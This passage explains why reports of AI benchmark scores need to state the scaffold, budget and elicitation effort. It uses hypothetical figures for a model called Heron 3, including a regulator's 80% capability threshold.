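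If a report leaves out the scaffold, a buyer can choose the wrong model. Suppose a rival scores 65% with the minimal shared scaffold. Heron 3, at 74%, seems to lead by 9 points, but with that same scaffold it scores 58% and trails by 7. The buyer would need the rival's score with a good product scaffold to know which model to buy. Leaving out the budget could mislead a small company just as badly, since it would get 52% if it could spend only $1 per fault.

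The field for elicitation effort matters most when someone wants reassurance from a low score. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 80% of these tasks. Heron 3 scored 74% after the engineers had worked on elicitation for three weeks, with little improvement at the end, so the score is moderately good evidence of what the model can do in one attempt. If they had spent only an afternoon, 74% would be a lower bound, and readers wouldn't know how much higher it could score. But if the people the regulator worries about can try five times and tell when they have succeeded, the relevant figure is 86%, which is over the threshold.

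Few readers will study thirteen rows, so the headline should include the conditions that change the result most. It could be "74% at the first attempt with its own scaffold, 58% with a shared one" for Heron 3, and "99.9% with OpenAI's context management, 62.7% with the standard harness" for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
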